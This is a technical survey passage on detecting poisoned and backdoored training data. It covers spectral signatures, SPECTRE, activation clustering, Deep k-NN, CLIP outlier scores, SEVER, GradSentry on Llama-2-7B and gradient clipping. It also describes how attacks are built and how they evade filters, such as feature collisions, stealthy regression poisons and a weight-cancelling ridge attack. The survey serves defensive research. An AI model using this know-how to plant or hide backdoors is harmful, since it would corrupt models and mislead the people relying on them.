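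Removing points from every class discards a lot of clean data when only one class is poisoned. With a limit of 250 poisons, the algorithm deletes 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 deleted images are clean, which is 7% of the clean data.

The filter can also fail outright. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on correctly labelled poisons whose representations lie close to those of the target class. Each test had 100 poisons among 800 images, and the researchers ran the filter on the class that contained them. It flagged 135 images per test, and in most tests none of these was a poison. Researchers still use and adapt the method. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of computer code.

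### SPECTRE

Natural variation in the clean data can hide a spectral signature. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) points out that scores based on the top direction do badly when clean data have high-variance directions. Suppose the clean representations of a class have a variance of 9 in one direction and 1 in another. Poisons make up 5% of the class and lie 6 units, or six standard deviations, from the clean mean in the second direction. They raise the variance there from 1 to about 2.7, which is far below 9. The top direction therefore follows the clean variation, so the poisons score close to 0.

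One remedy is whitening, which rescales the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction. To do this, the defender needs the variance of the clean data alone, but doesn't know which data are clean. If the defender measures the variance on all the data instead, whitening also reduces the variance in the direction of the poisons to 1, so no direction stands out.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) estimates the clean mean and covariance with robust statistics, methods designed to stay accurate when a minority of the points are corrupt. It then whitens all the representations with those estimates. In the example, the clean variance becomes 1 in both directions while the variance in the poisoned direction stays at 2.7, so the poisoned direction now ranks first. SPECTRE then scores the points with quantum entropy, which gives more weight to directions with more excess variance.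 Unlike a score that uses only the top direction, this score can catch poisons spread over several.

Hayase and colleagues report that SPECTRE completely removed the backdoor in every benchmark attack that had succeeded, including cases where earlier filters could not detect the poisons at all. But SPECTRE depends on a good estimate of the clean data's covariance and on poisons that still stand out after whitening.

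*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found much less consistent results with distilled datasets, in which a small number of synthetic images replace a large training set. SPECTRE separated the poisons well on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but not on CIFAR-10. On a third image dataset, STL10, its detection accuracy never exceeded 50%, even though the researchers specified which class to search. Distilled images are unusual training data, so these results are weak evidence of how often SPECTRE would fail on ordinary photographs.

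### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, a filter by Chen and colleagues, is used to find two groups in each class instead of one direction. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the activations of the last hidden layer and compresses them to ten dimensions. The defender then uses the k-means algorithm to divide each class into two clusters. The method relies on the assumption that clean and poisoned examples fall into different clusters.

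The difficulty is that k-means always returns two clusters, whether or not the class contains poison. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to tell the difference:

- **Size.** When 15% of a class was poisoned, the clusters usually held about 15% and 85% of the examples. Clean classes split more evenly, but sometimes as unevenly as 30% to 70%, which is also how a class with 30% poison would split.
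- **Separation.** The silhouette score measures how distinct two clusters are. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned classes scored more, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
- **Reclassification.** The defender deletes one cluster, trains a new model on the rest and uses it to classify the deleted examples. Clean examples mostly get their own label back, while dirty-label poisons go to the class they came from. In nine of ten poisoned classes, the new model assigned at least 90% of the deleted cluster to the original class. This was the most reliable test, but it requires training another model.

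Clustering separated the poisons almost perfectly on MNIST, traffic signs and film reviews. Poisons made up between 10% and 33% of the target class in these tests, so the results don't show how well the method works when poisons are rarer. Chen and colleagues also repaired the model with less computation than retraining from scratch. They restored the poisons' original labels and continued training, which took 14 passes through the relabelled examples instead of 80 through the full dataset.

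The separation score performed poorly in later tests. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studied triggers that work on unpoisoned models. Sets of images with and without these triggers had overlapping silhouette scores, and many clean sets scored as more suspicious than the sets with triggers. This fits the earlier explanation, since these networks had never trained on examples that linked the trigger to a label. A survey, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), notes that a related clustering method can't separate single-pixel poisons on CIFAR-10, the kind of trigger that spectral signatures handled worst.

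### The circularity of learned features

Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering all rely on a network that has trained on the poisons. Like the noise test described earlier, they may fail if that network hasn't learned the attack well. A longer training run or a different architecture could then still learn the attack from the poisons left after filtering. An attacker may also be able to design poisons whose features evade detection. Chen and colleagues thought this would be difficult because the attacker doesn't control the network's design or training, but spectral signatures failed against hidden triggers, which suggests that it is possible.

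How well filtering works also depends on the form of the trigger. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, judge that spectral and activation filters work against many dirty-label poisons that use a patch trigger, but that many classical data-cleaning tools work poorly when every poison has its own trigger. Without a shared trigger, the poisons are less likely to share a direction or a cluster.

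Filters can also miss a backdoor that the model has learned strongly. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* tested both kinds of filter on a spoken-command classifier on which the trigger worked 99.75% of the time.

| Filter | Poisons removed | Clean recordings removed | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 4.2% | 24.4% | 99.3% |
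| Spectral signatures | 70.3% | 43.3% | 99.5% |
| Clustering of label-free features | 99.6% | 7.4% | 1.7% |

The researchers suspected that the quiet trigger, a faint clap laid over the speech, was harder to detect than a patch on an image. Another possible explanation is the number of poisons. The attack added 5,407 poisons to the class "left", which had 3,577 clean recordings. Since poisons made up 60% of the class, a filter that treats the smaller or more distant group as suspicious would tend to remove the clean recordings.

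The filter that worked used features from a network trained on the same recordings without labels, so the false labels could not influence the features. It sorted the recordings from all classes into 1,000 clusters and deleted those whose label was in the minority in their cluster. The poisons were miscellaneous words labelled "left", and they fell into clusters with other miscellaneous words, whose correct labels were in the majority. The filter would probably have missed poisons with correct labels.

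### Deep k-NN

Some correctly labelled poisons do have different labels from their neighbours, because the attacker has altered their features. In a feature-collision attack, the attacker picks a target image, such as a particular plane, and slightly changes some pictures of frogs until their representations are close to the target's. People still see frogs, so the label "frog" is correct. But when the network learns to classify these pictures as frogs, it tends to classify the plane as a frog too.

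*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that finds such poisons by a vote among neighbours. For every training example, the filter finds the k nearest neighbours in the network's penultimate layer and counts their labels. It removes the example if its label is not the most common among them. Unlike the k-NN distance score, this rule can catch a poison in a dense region if most of its neighbours have a different label.

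The vote works only if k is large enough. Suppose five poisoned ships surround a target frog, with 50 clean frogs nearby. If k = 3, a poison's three nearest neighbours may all be other poisons, so the filter keeps it. If k = 11, at most four are poisons and the rest are frogs, so the filter removes it. More generally, k should be more than twice the number of poisons. The defender doesn't know that number, but Peri and colleagues found that a k between one and two times the size of the largest class worked well. Much larger values removed too many clean examples.

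On CIFAR-10, the Deep k-NN filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons, tested in 16 sets of 50, and 0.6% of the clean images. It also removed all 510 poisons from a convex-polytope attack, in which several poisons surround the target in feature space. That test used 102 sets of five poisons in a fine-tuning set of 500 images, and the filter deleted 4.3% of the clean ones. None of the attacks succeeded after filtering. Removing the images furthest from their class mean in feature space caught only 395 of the feature-collision poisons. It caught 509 of the convex-polytope poisons, but deleted twice as many clean images as Deep k-NN.

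In both tests, the features came from a network trained on clean data. Deep k-NN assumed such a network, which avoids the problem of poisoned features, but a defender whose whole dataset is suspect may not have one. The filter also needs enough clean examples of the target's true class. It began to fail when that class was less than 70% as large as the others, though copying its examples until the classes were equal fixed this. *Bullseye Polytope* found that most poisons pass the filter if they outnumber the clean examples of the target's class, because their label then wins the vote.

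Peri and colleagues warn that the method may work less well on attacks that don't cluster poisons around the target. In the gradient-matching test described earlier, it caught only 8% of the poisons.

### Isolated points in web-scale data

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* shows that simple neighbour scores can work very well on CLIP training data. The study used the 2.3 million image-caption pairs still available from CC3M, a web collection. The researchers trained a CLIP model on the suspect data, extracted its image representations and scored them in random batches of 1,024.

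The simplest score, k-dist, is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. A refinement called SLOF compares that distance with the same distance for each of the k neighbours o:

SLOF(x) = (1/k) Σₒ k-dist(x) / k-dist(o)

If a point is 0.6 from its k-th neighbour and its neighbours are each 0.3 from theirs, its score is 0.6/0.3 = 2, meaning it lies in a sparser area than they do. Another score, DAO, raises each ratio to a power that reflects how many dimensions the data locally occupy. With four local dimensions, the same point would score 2⁴ = 16.

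The random batches help explain why coordination doesn't protect the poisons here. In the full dataset, poisons with the same trigger cluster tightly, and each may have hundreds of others nearby. But at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch that contains one poison has a 90% chance of containing no others. In that case, the poison's nearest neighbours are clean images, which are far away. As the poisoning rate rises, more poisons land in the same batch and their k-dist falls sharply, but the scores in the study still identified poisons at rates up to 10%.

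The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. They tested two image networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16.

| Attack | ResNet-50, k-dist | ResNet-50, SLOF | ViT-B-16, k-dist | ViT-B-16, SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch trigger | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
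| Blended image as trigger | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.4% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 98.5% | 98.7% | 78.3% | 86.2% |
| Patch on correctly captioned images | 96.8% | 97.1% | 69.2% | 71.5% |
| Single target image | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.7% | 98.5% |

Detection was worst for correctly captioned poisons on the transformer, where the attack succeeded only 19% of the time. On ResNet-50, the same type of attack succeeded 95% of the time and was much easier to detect. The study recommends cleaning the data with ResNet-50 features and then training any model on what remains.

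Precision is still low when poisons are this rare. If the defender deletes the top 1% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, at least 99% of the deleted pairs are clean. Losing clean pairs is easier to accept with web data, because many of the outliers are junk. Some of the highest-scoring images in CC3M showed only a message that the image was no longer available, while their captions described something else. Scoring took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, but the CLIP model has to be trained first, which takes about 100 processor-hours.

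The filter also found a backdoor in CC3M that nobody seems to have planted. The dataset contains 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. When the researchers recovered a cake-like trigger from their own model and pasted it onto other photographs, the model responded as it would to the cake pictures 92% of the time. A public model trained on a larger collection had the same backdoor, and a trigger recovered from it worked 99% of the time.

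### Text for fine-tuning

Outlier detectors have done much worse on text written to look ordinary. Furukawa and Oprea (September 2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested them on a dataset for teaching mathematics to a language model, with 100 poisons among 5,040 benign examples. Every poison was a sensible exchange about mathematics, and some asked for a question on a given topic and were answered with a suitable one. After training on the poisons, the model was more likely to reveal questions that other people had contributed.

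The researchers tried three text anomaly detectors, CVDD, DATE and SIK, on the instructions, the responses and the two together. They set each detector to flag 2% of the examples, the true poisoning rate. They also asked a language model to judge the quality and safety of each example. The best result came from applying CVDD, which learns a description of normal text, to the responses alone. It reached an F1 of 0.378, with a precision of 37% and a true positive rate of 39%. The next best F1 was 0.139, and the language model's was 0.024. Five of the ten combinations found no poisons.

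These detectors worked from the text itself, without using representations from the model trained on the poisons. The test is therefore closer to searching raw pixels for a trigger than to the CLIP study, and it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model's features would have exposed the attack. The detectors also scored each example separately, after the researchers had removed duplicates. The most distinctive thing about the poisons may have been that many contained the same kind of request, which is hard to detect one example at a time.

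## SEVER: finding outliers in the gradients

A small group of poisons can change a model much only by pushing its parameters in the same direction, so poisons that look ordinary one at a time may still share a direction in their gradients. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) filters training data by searching the per-example gradients for this shared push. The method resembles spectral signatures, but it uses gradients instead of representations and retrains the model after each round of deletions. It also guarantees a limit on how far a small group of poisons can shift the model.

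### Why harmful poisons must stand out together

Training ends where the average gradient over the training set is close to zero. Suppose a share ε of the data is poisoned, and the clean and poisoned gradients have averages g_c and g_p at the end of training. If the training loss has no other terms, then

(1 − ε) g_c + ε g_p = 0

Training on the clean data alone would have continued until g_c was zero. The length of g_c, written δ, therefore measures how strongly the poisons are pulling the model away from a good fit to the clean data. To hold the model there, the poisons need an average gradient of length δ(1 − ε)/ε in the opposite direction, which is 19δ when 5% of the data is poisoned. The two averages are then δ/ε apart, or 20δ, and this gap adds

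ε(1 − ε)(δ/ε)² = δ²(1 − ε)/ε

to the variance of the gradients along the line between them. So a small group of poisons can't pull the model far without greatly raising the variance in one direction. A single poison of ordinary gradient length, pushing in a direction of its own, barely raises the variance anywhere, but it barely changes the average gradient either.

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), by most of the same researchers, had already used this fact in a filter for estimating the mean of partly corrupted data. The algorithm finds the direction in which the points vary most. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, it returns the ordinary mean. Otherwise it deletes the points that lie further out in that direction than clean data plausibly would, and repeats the process on the rest. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional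 Robust Statistics* (2019) explains that a few corrupted points can raise the variance a lot only if they lie far out, so it's possible to pick a set of extreme points that are mostly corrupted.

### From gradients to scores

SEVER applies the same filter to the gradients of a trained model:

1. Train the model as usual on the current data, which gives parameters w.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss on each point at w, and subtract the average gradient ḡ.
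3. Stack the results into a matrix with one row per point, and find its top singular vector v, the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Score each point by its squared projection on v, τᵢ = ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)².
5. Delete some of the points with the highest scores and return to step 1.

In linear regression, for example, the gradient for a point (x, y) is x(w·x − y), the input multiplied by the prediction error. A point gets a high score if this product is large and lies along v.

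Suppose a model has 500 parameters and 50,000 training points, of which 2,500 (5%) are poisons. We measure every gradient from the average clean gradient. The clean gradients have a variance of 1 in each coordinate, so a typical one has length √500, or about 22. The poisons all have the same gradient, of length 10. A filter that deletes the longest gradients keeps every poison, because the poisons' gradients are less than half as long as a typical clean one.

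Along the poisons' direction, however, the variance is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.7

compared with about 1 in any other direction, so v points almost exactly at the poisons. The poisons have moved the average gradient by 0.5, which leaves them 9.5 from it and gives each a score of about 90. A typical clean point scores about 1. Any cut-off between 30 and 90 would delete all the poisons and almost certainly no clean points.

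The large number of samples matters because, even among clean gradients, the variance is higher in some directions than in others by chance. With 500 parameters and 50,000 points, the highest variance is about 1.2. With only 500 points it is about 4, so poisons would have to stand out from much more noise.

### How many points to delete

The theoretical version of SEVER deletes points using a random threshold. The defender first checks the average score, which equals the variance along v. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of the clean gradients in any direction. If the average score is below a constant multiple of σ², the filter deletes nothing and SEVER returns the current model. Otherwise the defender draws a threshold T uniformly between zero and the highest score and deletes every point that scores T or more. A point with half the highest score therefore has a 50% chance of being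 deleted.

In the example, all 2,500 poisons share the highest score, so the first round deletes them all. It also deletes about 660 of the 47,500 clean points on average, though an unlucky draw of T close to zero would delete many more.

The random threshold makes the number of points deleted from each group proportional, on average, to the group's total score. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that when the variance is above the limit, the poisons account for at least half of the total score. On average, a round therefore deletes at least as many poisons as clean points. Other versions delete points more gradually, such as the one in *Communication-efficient distributed eigenspace estimation with arbitrary node failures* (2022), which removes one point at a time, chosen with probability proportional to its score.

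For their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version, which deletes the fraction p of points with the highest scores and repeats this for r rounds. It doesn't need σ, but the defender needs a rough idea of the poisoning rate to choose p. It also has no stopping test, so it deletes just as many points from a clean dataset.

The SEVER paper also considers filtering the gradients at every training step. This works under weaker assumptions about the data, but each step would have to process the whole dataset. SEVER filters only after training has finished and usually needs just a few rounds, so it takes a few times as much computation as ordinary training. The defender can also keep using whatever training software suits the problem.

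### The guarantee

Let f̄(w) be the expected loss on clean data. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 90%, the theoretical version returns parameters w at which

‖∇f̄(w)‖ ≤ γ + O(σ√ε)

Here γ is the imprecision of the training algorithm itself, and O(σ√ε) means at most some constant times σ√ε. Such a w is an approximate critical point, meaning that no small change to the parameters would reduce the clean loss quickly. The theorem has two conditions:

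- At every w that training could reach, the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction.
- The average gradient of the clean training points is within σ√ε of the true average, which requires enough data.

The square root comes from the earlier formula. SEVER stops only when the variance along v is at most Cσ², for some constant C. The remaining poisons then satisfy δ²(1 − ε)/ε ≤ Cσ², so their pull δ is at most σ√(Cε/(1 − ε)). The full proof also has to account for the clean points that SEVER deletes by mistake. It allows SEVER to delete up to 11ε of the data, or 11% when 1% is poisoned.

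The number of parameters d does not appear in the bound. By contrast, *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound for filtering by gradient length alone that grows as ε√d. With 5% poison, √ε is 0.22 for a model of any size, while ε√d is 1.1 with 500 parameters and about 580 with 134 million.

The theorem's guarantee depends heavily on the limit on the variance. A direction of high natural variance can hide poisons from SEVER, as it can from spectral signatures. If the clean gradients in the example had a variance of 9 in one such direction, the theorem would still hold, but with σ = 3 instead of 1. Then σ√ε would be 0.67, more than the poisons' actual pull of 0.5. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets often have a few directions of high variance and many of low variance, and suggest that a better version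 of SEVER could take advantage of this.

The theorem also requires more data than most defenders have. For SVMs, the number of samples must grow roughly as d/ε. In the spam dataset used in the next experiment, d/ε is over 500,000, but there are only 4,137 training emails. For linear regression, the requirement grows as d⁵/ε², which almost no real dataset can meet. The theory explains why SEVER should work, but it doesn't guarantee the experimental results.

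### Spam and drug design

Diakonikolas and colleagues compared SEVER with five other defences. Four delete points by a different score: the input's distance from the mean, the loss, the gradient's length, or the gradient's distance from the average gradient. The fifth, RANSAC, fits the model to many random subsets and keeps the best fit. The researchers gave RANSAC an advantage by using the test results to choose the best fit.

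| Task | Poisons per 100 clean | Without poison | SEVER | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam, test error | 1 | 3% | 7.34% | 13.43% to 20.48% |
| Drug design, mean squared error | 10 | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |

The spam classifier was a linear SVM with 5,116 word features. The researchers generated poisons with Koh and colleagues' attack algorithm under 96 settings, and the table gives the worst result for each defence. Each of the other defences did badly under at least one setting, though no single setting defeated them all. SEVER's worst result over these settings was 7.34%, but Koh and colleagues had built their attack to evade other filters, so an attacker who planned for SEVER might do more damage.

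With 3 poisons per 100 clean emails, SEVER's worst error rose to 13.53%. The error was at most 7% on 42 of the 48 attacks examined but much higher on the other six. The cause was the SVM's hinge loss, which is zero for any point well on the correct side of the boundary, so the point's gradient is zero too. In those six attacks, some poisons moved the boundary so far that the SVM assigned other poisons their given labels, which hid them from the filter. After SEVER deleted the first group and retrained, the model misclassified the hidden poisons and their scores rose sharply.

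The researchers had used only two rounds of deletion. With a third round, and fewer deletions in each, the error on all six attacks was at most 7.4%. A filter that scores the data only once would have missed the hidden poisons.

The drug-design task was to predict protein activity from 410 features, using ridge regression on 3,084 examples. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The attack takes advantage of the fact that the fitted weights depend on the sum of xᵢyᵢ over all the training points. If the clean points have the sum Xᵀy, the attacker can give each of the k poisons

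x = Xᵀy / (αk) and y = −β

The poisons then add −(β/α)Xᵀy to the sum. When α = β, this exactly cancels the clean data's contribution, so all the weights are zero and the model predicts the same value for every input. The attacker can adjust α and β separately to balance the damage against how visible the poisons are.

The researchers tuned these two numbers to fool the other defences. Most of those defences then did worse than no defence, because they deleted mainly clean points, which increased the poisons' share of the data. SEVER's error was 0.19 above the clean model's, compared with 0.28 for the best alternative. Its error also stayed fairly low when the researchers tuned the attack against SEVER instead. With only a few poisons, all the methods improved on the model trained without poison, apparently because the drug data contained natural outliers that every method removed.

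The contrast was larger on artificial data with 500 features. Adding 1.5 poisoned points per 100 clean ones could raise the error of an SVM protected by a loss filter from 5.8% to above 30%. SEVER's error was at most 9.05% under the attacks that hurt it most.

### Deep networks

SEVER is harder to use on deep networks, partly because the gradient matrix is so large. The face classifier VGG-16, for example, has 134 million parameters, so with 7,000 training images and four bytes per number, the matrix would take up about 3.8 terabytes. Restricting it to the 8,000 or so parameters of the last layer reduces this to about 220 megabytes. The defender can also avoid storing the matrix by recomputing the gradients on each pass, but that takes time. Liu and colleagues add that computing gradients one example at a time is itself slow and works poorly with batch normalisation, a common component that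 makes the output for each example depend on the others processed with it.

A more basic problem is that deep networks can memorise wrong labels. Once a network has fitted every poison, the loss on each is almost zero, so their gradients shrink towards zero, as they did for the hidden spam poisons. In the spam experiment, deleting the visible poisons exposed the rest, but a network that can fit every example may leave no visible poisons to delete. The theorem still applies to such models if its conditions hold, but its guarantee is weaker. When the loss is convex, an approximate critical point has close to the lowest possible loss, whereas a neural network may have many critical points, some much worse than others.

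*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) tested SEVER on the MNIST digits. The attack used a neural network to generate altered digits with correct labels, 3 for every 100 training images. Each filter then deleted 3% of the data. The influence filter estimates how much each point affected the trained parameters and deletes the most influential points. The table shows the loss of test accuracy in percentage points.

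| Model | No filter | Loss filter | Influence filter | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.56 | 2.45 | 2.13 |
| Three-layer network | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

SEVER was the best of the three filters on every model. It prevented about a quarter of the damage to logistic regression, but only about an eighth of the damage to either neural network. The paper calls SEVER a potentially good defence against this attack, which seems generous given that most of the damage remained even though the attacker had not tried to evade it.

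### Attacks on a small group

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) studies attacks that raise the error on one group of similar inputs but not on others. The attacker adds examples that resemble the group but are mislabeled. The researchers trained the last layer of VGG-16 to classify faces by gender and attacked small clusters of similar faces. They gave SEVER the exact number of poisoned examples and ran it for up to five rounds. The table shows the rise in error on each attacked group, in percentage points, without SEVER and then with it.

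| Poisons per group member | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 → −2 | 12 → 13 | 12 → 8 | 12 → −1 |
| 1 | 26 → 21 | 18 → 10 | 18 → 2 | 14 → 4 |
| 2 | 48 → 17 | 31 → 17 | 29 → 18 | 24 → 18 |

On average SEVER halved the damage, but its effect on any one group was hard to predict. The paper suggests this is because the model learns the poisons' label for a group when poisons outnumber the clean examples in it. The clean examples then have the high losses and large gradients, so the filter deletes them and makes the attack stronger. This happened in an artificial example with 20 real points and 30 poisons in one group.

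These failures don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the average loss over all clean data. A group that makes up 1% of the data contributes little to that average, so a model can misclassify the whole group and still be close to a critical point. The same reasoning applies to backdoors and attacks on a single image. A backdoored model can fit the clean data very well, because none of it contains the trigger. SEVER might still find the poisons behind a backdoor, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

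### Many weak poisons, or very few

An attacker who adds more poisons can shift the average gradient further while making each poison less conspicuous. Suppose the defender in the 500-parameter example accepts any variance up to 2. If 5% of the data is poisoned, the attacker can place the poisons up to 4.7 from the clean average, which shifts the average gradient by up to 0.24. If 20% is poisoned, the poisons must stay within 2.7, where some clean points also lie, but they can shift the average by up to 0.55.

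Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, built attacks of this kind on models that predict a number. They argue that large poisoning rates are realistic when the data come from sensors, because many devices share the same vulnerability, so an attacker who can compromise one can easily compromise the rest. Their attack balances damage against detectability by keeping the poisoned points close to the clean model's predictions. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence is in use.

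They tested SEVER and two other defences on four datasets, including loan interest rates and house prices. When the attack was designed mainly for stealth, most of the defences made linear regression less accurate than it was with no defence. Even when the attack was designed without regard to stealth, some defences helped only if less than about 15% of the data was poisoned. On the loan data, the defences generally helped deep networks less than linear regression. They also point out that, with most such defences, a wrong estimate of the poisoning rate can harm even a model trained on clean data.

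Very rare poisons cause the opposite problem. If only 50 of the 50,000 points in the example were poisons, with the same gradient of length 10, they would raise the variance along their direction from 1 to about 1.1. Chance alone produces a variance of 1.2 in some direction, so SEVER would probably choose the wrong direction. Fifty poisons would hardly change the average gradient and would do little harm in an indiscriminate attack, but a few dozen can be enough for a backdoor.

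### Scoring each gradient by itself

One way to avoid both problems is to stop comparing examples with one another. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, apply this idea to backdoors in language models that a defender fine-tunes on untrusted data. They compute the gradient for one example in the model's output layer, which turns internal activations into scores for each possible next token. This gradient is a matrix, so it has singular values of its own. The researchers take part of the matrix, find the 16 largest singular values, divide each by their sum to get p₁ to p₁₆, and compute the normalised entropy

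H = −(1/log 16) Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

H is close to 0 when one direction dominates the gradient and close to 1 when all 16 are equally strong. The researchers argue that a poisoned example has to train the model on both the normal task and the response to the trigger, which spreads its gradient over more directions. A high H is therefore suspicious, and the defender sets the threshold in the gap between the low and high scores.

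Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on the language model Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, at a poisoning rate of 10%. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time. GradSentry caught every poison and reduced every attack's success rate to zero. They report that it works at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example. On the dataset WebQA, however, only 54% to 58% of the examples it deleted were poisons.

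The attacks may have made the task easier. All four added the same phrase to the answer, an invitation to click on a malicious link. The output-layer gradient is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each token the model learns to produce, so the gradient of a longer answer can spread over more directions whether or not the answer is poisoned. Answers in these datasets tend to be short, so the added phrase would raise H through length alone. A backdoor that replaced one short answer with another would be a harder test.

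## The size and direction of each example's gradient

GradSentry scores the gradient of a model's output layer. In an ordinary classifier, a short formula for this gradient shows why its length is a poor sign of poisoning and why its direction can be a better one.

### The last-layer gradient

Most classifiers end in a linear layer. It multiplies the representation h by a weight matrix W to get one score per class, z = Wh, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ). The loss for an example with label y is −log p_y. If we differentiate it with respect to the scores, we get the predicted probabilities minus the right answer: p_y − 1 for the label and pⱼ for every other class. Since z = Wh, the gradient for the weights is

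∇ℓ = (p − e_y) hᵀ

where e_y is the one-hot label, a vector with a 1 in the label's position and 0 everywhere else. The length of this matrix is the product of two lengths:

‖∇ℓ‖ = ‖p − e_y‖ · ‖h‖

Suppose there are three classes and ‖h‖ is 10.

| Predicted probabilities | Label | p − e_y | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 1 | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 3.7 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 3 | (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) | 11.6 |
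| (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) | 3 | (0.001, 0.001, −0.002) | 0.02 |

The first two rows describe the same input with different labels. The gradient is three times as long when the model assigns the label a low probability. So a filter that deletes the longest gradients, like the baselines that SEVER outperformed, mostly deletes examples whose labels the model finds improbable. Some of these may be dirty-label poisons, but others are accidental labelling errors or clean examples that are hard to classify. *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (2024) uses outliers among the gradients to find mislabelled and otherwise harmful examples in data that nobody has attacked. Correctly labelled poisons may never have long gradients, because the model can assign their labels a high probability from the start.

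The third row shows the second example after the model has learned it. Its gradient is now almost 500 times shorter, and a filter would rank it among the least suspicious points in the dataset. The ranking therefore depends heavily on when the filter measures the gradient.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, showed that training examples with short gradients can still strongly affect a network's predictions. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 photographs and 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The networks then classified every new zero as an airplane, while networks trained without the zeros were close to guessing. Yet the loss on the training zeros was usually several orders of magnitude below the loss on the photographs, and gradient length closely tracked loss. Four existing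 methods for tracing a prediction to the training examples behind it all depend on gradient length in some way, and none consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential examples.

### What the direction adds

The same formula gives the angle between the gradients of two examples. Its cosine is the product of two other cosines:

cos(∇ℓ, ∇ℓ′) = cos(p − e_y, p′ − e_y′) × cos(h, h′)

Two gradients, whatever their lengths, point the same way when the model makes the same kind of error on similar representations. If h stays the same, the gradients in the second and third rows of the table have a cosine of 0.95, so the gradient's direction has hardly changed even though its length has fallen almost to zero.

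Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore divided every gradient by its own length. Their best method, GAS, takes the cosine between a training example's gradient and the gradient of a test prediction, and adds up these cosines over several checkpoints saved during training. The five examples it ranked highest were then consistently zeros. For large networks, they also recommend rescaling each layer's gradient separately. In one of their tests, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the target's gradient, so they could outweigh the rest of the network.

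GAS needs a test input to compare with, so a defender can't use it to screen a dataset without knowing the attacker's target. Hammoudeh and Lowd get around this by checking a list of inputs the defender is worried about. If an input has an unusual number of very influential training examples, they delete those examples. This works for a company that knows which few predictions an attacker might want to change, but only after it has trained a model on the poisoned data.

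### Limiting gradients instead of deleting examples

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) measured how the gradients of poisons and clean points differ over the course of training in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. In one test on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, they blended pictures of coats into pictures of dresses and labelled the results "dress". The average gradient of these poisons was larger than that of the clean images, and the two pointed in conflicting directions, with a negative cosine between them. The difference in size was greater when a model that had already learned the clean data was trained further, because the clean gradients were small by then.

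In another test, the poisoned images had a white square in the corner and the label "coat". Their gradients also stood out at first, but as the network learned the trigger, the ratio of poison to clean gradient length fell towards zero. Backdoor examples can therefore look abnormal early in training but more normal than clean examples by the end.

Hong and colleagues decided against a filter, because poisons that closely resemble clean data are hard to pick out. They tried to limit the influence of every example instead, using DP-SGD, a training method designed to protect privacy. It shortens any per-example gradient g that exceeds a limit C,

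g ← g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

and then adds random noise. With C = 4, the gradient of length 11.6 in the table shrinks to 4 and the one of length 3.7 stays as it is, so the unlikely label no longer gives the example three times as much influence.

Clipping gradients or adding noise to them worked best when the attack was crude or used very few poisoned examples. With 40 randomly mislabelled points for every 100 clean ones, a linear classifier lost 2.8% of its accuracy under ordinary training and 1.1% with clipping. In a targeted attack with a single poisoned example, DP-SGD cut the success rate from 47% to 9% on a dataset of shopping records. On CIFAR-10, clipping cut it from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. Adding noise gave about the same protection, and the model lost 15% of its accuracy.

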